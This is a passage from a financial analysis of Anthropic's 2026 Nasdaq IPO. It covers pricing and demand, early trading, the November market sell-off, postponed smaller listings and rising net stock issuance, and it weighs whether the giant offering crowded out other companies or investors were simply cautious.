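|---|---|---|
| Raised at pricing | $75.0 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Raised with over-allotment shares | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Orders compared with shares offered | A little over 3 times | About 6 times, before the increase in size |
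| Part sold to individuals | 20% | About 15% |
| First-day rise | 19% | 17% |

The CODEW's *IPO Watch* (2026) takes the figure of six times from Bloomberg. Six times the original offering would be about $386 billion at the top of the first range, or a little under five times what Anthropic finally sold. Very large orders drove the demand, according to people cited by Dina. As with Oura's offering, the price and size are better evidence of demand than the multiple. The banks sold 19% more shares than they first planned, and buyers paid for them in full.

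Individuals bought a smaller part of Anthropic's offering than of SpaceX's in June. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for them (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*), but they reportedly received about 15% (第一财经, 2026, *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者*). SpaceX had sold them 20% (Evans, 2026, *SpaceX IPO*). At pricing, institutions therefore paid about $69 billion for Anthropic shares in a much weaker market, compared with $60 billion for SpaceX's. It is unclear whether individuals received a smaller part because they ordered less or because the banks preferred institutions.

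Pricing above the range is less impressive because the range was cautious. The top of the range valued Anthropic at $1.4 trillion, well short of the $2 trillion some had suggested weeks earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that different terms went out to banks the evening before the roadshow and came back within hours. The terms Anthropic filed were somewhat smaller and cheaper. At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, still a quarter below the $2 trillion suggested earlier.

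Anthropic listed at a lower price than some had expected, while Oura and Nscale waited. It could probably have waited too, since it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Dina's account of its filing. Its willingness to sell at that price may partly explain why its result differed from theirs.

Investors were also willing to pay a high price for an AI company with large losses. At $83 a share, Anthropic was valued at about 46 times its annualized revenue for the first half of 2026. SB Energy, which had no data centres in operation, had sought 180 to 215 times on the same measure. Anthropic's loss from January to September came to $104 billion, though a single non-recurring charge made up much of that, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

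### Trading up to early December

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34% above the offer price, valuing the company at close to $2 trillion, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). They closed just over $97, about 13% below the opening price but 17% above the $83 offer price.

By 3 December the price had risen to $121.04, 46% above the offer price and 25% above the first close. That valued the company at roughly $2.2 trillion, more than the figure people had discussed before the sell-off. Expected buying by funds that track the Nasdaq-100 may account for some of the rise. The over-allotment increased the number of shares the public can trade by 15% from the original 980 million, so those funds will need to buy more than the original number implies.

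More than 800 million shares traded on the first day, according to EconoTimes. At around $100 each, they were worth some $80 billion. Some shares were sold several times, but many sellers must have been investors who had received theirs the night before. US share trades normally settle in one business day, so these investors soon had their money back, plus a profit, and could have put it into another offering.

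### The November sell-off

On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index of nearly all the companies on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI projects would raise money, whether the spending would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterms would slow data centre construction. It did not list the supply of Anthropic shares among these worries.

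The market had been falling for weeks by then. The index's figures imply it had lost about 7% from its record before 5 November. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by more than 10% in October and again in November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Anthropic did not publish its finances until 26 October, after much of that month's fall. But investors already knew a very large offering was coming, and some may have sold other AI shares early to free up money for it.

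Recent listings were weak too, including SpaceX and most of October's biopharma companies, so investors who had bought new shares that year had reason to be careful about any new offering.

Major US indexes reached seven-month lows on 19 November, the day Anthropic started trading, and Asian markets fell by up to 4% early the next day. Stan, citing *The Guardian*, attributes the US fall to worries about the outlook for AI. The timing suggests that a shortage of cash could also have contributed, because buyers had to pay for their Anthropic shares on 20 November and some would have been selling other stocks to raise the money. Anthropic rose 17% from its offer price while the rest of the market fell, as one would expect if investors were swapping other shares for Anthropic's.

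The fall was much too large for the offering alone to explain. On Gabaix and Koijen's high estimate of how strongly purchases move prices, selling $93.5 billion of other US stocks would have lowered the market by about 0.6%. At the end of November, the S&P 500 was roughly 8% below its 6 October record and the Nasdaq Composite about 14% below its own, according to The News International's *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs flood US stock market with new supply* (2026). The Nasdaq had therefore lost only about two more percentage points since 5 November, although Anthropic had marketed its shares and collected the money in that time.

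### Other offerings and Moynihan's statement

At least two smaller companies planned US listings during Anthropic's roadshow. The Swiss dental technology company vVARDIS cut the size of its New York offering before its planned debut. This may have been because funds were saving money for Anthropic, or because few investors wanted the shares at the proposed price. Windward Bio, a Swiss drug developer, arranged for the drug company Sanofi to buy $50 million of its shares privately alongside its Nasdaq offering. On 13 November, The CODEW still described both listings as scheduled.

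Brian Moynihan, chief executive of Bank of America, said in mid-November that some smaller companies were moving share offerings to early 2027 to give investors time to absorb Anthropic's debut. He added that the deals remained viable, according to EconoTimes. Like SB Energy, these companies were waiting to list after Anthropic instead of rushing to list before it.

His bank helped manage Anthropic's offering and was also an underwriter for Aggreko, so he was well placed to know what investors and waiting companies were saying. But like Bloomberg's unnamed sources in August, he had a reason to prefer this explanation over one that blamed a low price. The delays put off his bank's fees, so at least he was not trying to hurry clients into a sale.

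A shortage of cash alone would not require such a long wait. Funds could spend the money left over from their unfilled orders as soon as Anthropic priced its shares, so some of the smaller companies could have listed in the first half of December.

Companies that had not yet listed had another reason to wait, because their accounts were now too old and they needed third-quarter figures, which they could use until mid-February. Thanksgiving, on 26 November, also shortened the time left before the Christmas holidays. January was therefore a natural time to list for a company that had missed the autumn, and a quiet fortnight after Anthropic's debut was likely in any case. A similar lull had followed the May deadline for new accounts, before SpaceX listed.

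### New shares and company buybacks

On 30 November, Reuters' *Giant AI stock listings undercut key source of support for US stocks* (2026) described a slower way in which giant offerings can hurt other stocks. For years, US companies bought back more shares than they issued, which returned cash to investors and left them with fewer shares to hold. In the article, Jay Ritter put these buybacks at about $1 trillion a year.

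Federal Reserve data show that net stock issuance, the value of new shares minus the value of those that companies retire, has turned positive. It was minus $602.9 billion in 2023, $205.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $612.8 billion in the second. EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026) attributes the change to AI companies selling more shares and technology companies spending money on AI that they might otherwise have used for buybacks.

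The quarterly figures are almost certainly annual rates, or the quarter's amount multiplied by four, which is how the Fed usually publishes them. Reuters attributes most of the second-quarter jump of $408 billion to SpaceX, which raised $86 billion. That fits an annual rate, because a quarter of $408 billion is $102 billion. Dividing by four also puts actual net issuance in the quarter at about $153 billion.

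Even that amount is hard to reach from public share sales alone. If companies were still buying back $250 billion of shares a quarter, they must have issued about $400 billion. Yet they had sold only $344.7 billion of shares and convertible bonds in all of 2026 up to mid-July, according to Dealogic data in 金融界's *科技巨头掀起融资狂潮！华尔街开始担忧* (2026). Buybacks may have fallen well below Ritter's figure, or the Fed may also count private funding rounds, such as Anthropic's $65 billion round in May. Private rounds take less money from the funds that buy ordinary listed shares.

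More shares will reach the market as lock-ups end. The investment firm GMO assumes that shareholders will eventually sell about 35% of SpaceX and 40% of Anthropic, and estimates that the added supply could lower US stocks by 15% to 20% over 30 months. This prediction is very pessimistic. At Anthropic's offer price, 40% of the company is worth about $600 billion. SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling less than 5% of its shares, according to 董, in *超级IPO、超级增发不断！天量融资之下，美股“核心亮点之一”已经没了*, so 35% of the company is worth at least $525 billion. Together, the two stakes equal about 1.5% of the US market. Even on Gabaix and Koijen's estimate, selling them would lower the market by between 7% and 8%. GMO must be assuming stronger effects or also counting other companies' shares.

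Past giant IPOs suggest a milder effect. Noah Weisberger of BCA Research studied about 12,000 IPOs over 40 years and found that the S&P 500 tended to do worse than usual in the 12 months after very large ones. The index's median gain over those 12 months was still 8%, and it fell about a fifth of the time, according to 董. In 2021, when companies issued shares at a similar pace, the index rose 27%, according to 金融界.

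Owen Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, called the wave of new shares "a symptom of overpricing". If he is right, weak returns after the offerings would not prove that the offerings caused them.

Still, the supply of new shares makes it harder to tell whether large offerings crowded out smaller ones or the market was simply bad. Oura and Holtec blamed the market, not Anthropic, for their postponements. If share sales by SpaceX, SK Hynix and Alphabet helped weaken that market, giant offerings may have harmed smaller ones even if no fund turned down Oura to save money for Anthropic.

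### Why one listing cannot separate the causes

The table compares two explanations for the same events. One is that Anthropic drew money and attention away from other companies. The other is that investors had become cautious for other reasons.

| Event | Anthropic drew money away | Investors had become cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Companies postponed from mid-September | Fits if funds were saving cash two months ahead | Fits |
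| Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November | Fits if investors sold before the roadshow | Fits |
| Indexes reached seven-month lows on 19 November | Fits | Fits |
| Anthropic sold extra shares above its range | Fits | Fits if the caution did not extend to Anthropic |
| Smaller companies planned to wait until 2027 | Fits poorly, since funds had cash again in November | Fits |

Strong demand for Anthropic's shares shows that investors had money, but not that they would have put it into other companies. A fund can be short of cash for Oura because it wants so much Anthropic stock. The timing of the postponements is better evidence against crowding out as the main cause, because they began about two months before Anthropic's roadshow.

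Daily share prices would not establish whether the offering pushed down other stocks. Investors knew about it for months and could sell other stocks at any time, so the effect need not appear on the day of pricing or the first day of trading. AI shares should fall more than other stocks whether investors are replacing them with Anthropic or doubt that AI spending will pay off.

SpaceX's IPO offers a rough comparison. It was almost as large as Anthropic's but took place in a stronger market. Another 18 companies listed in June, and SK Hynix followed within a month of SpaceX's debut. June and July were busier than November, which suggests that a giant IPO does much more harm to other listings when investors are already cautious. But by November the same investors had also paid for SpaceX, SK Hynix and part of Alphabet's $85 billion share sale, so they may have had less money left for companies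 listing after Anthropic.
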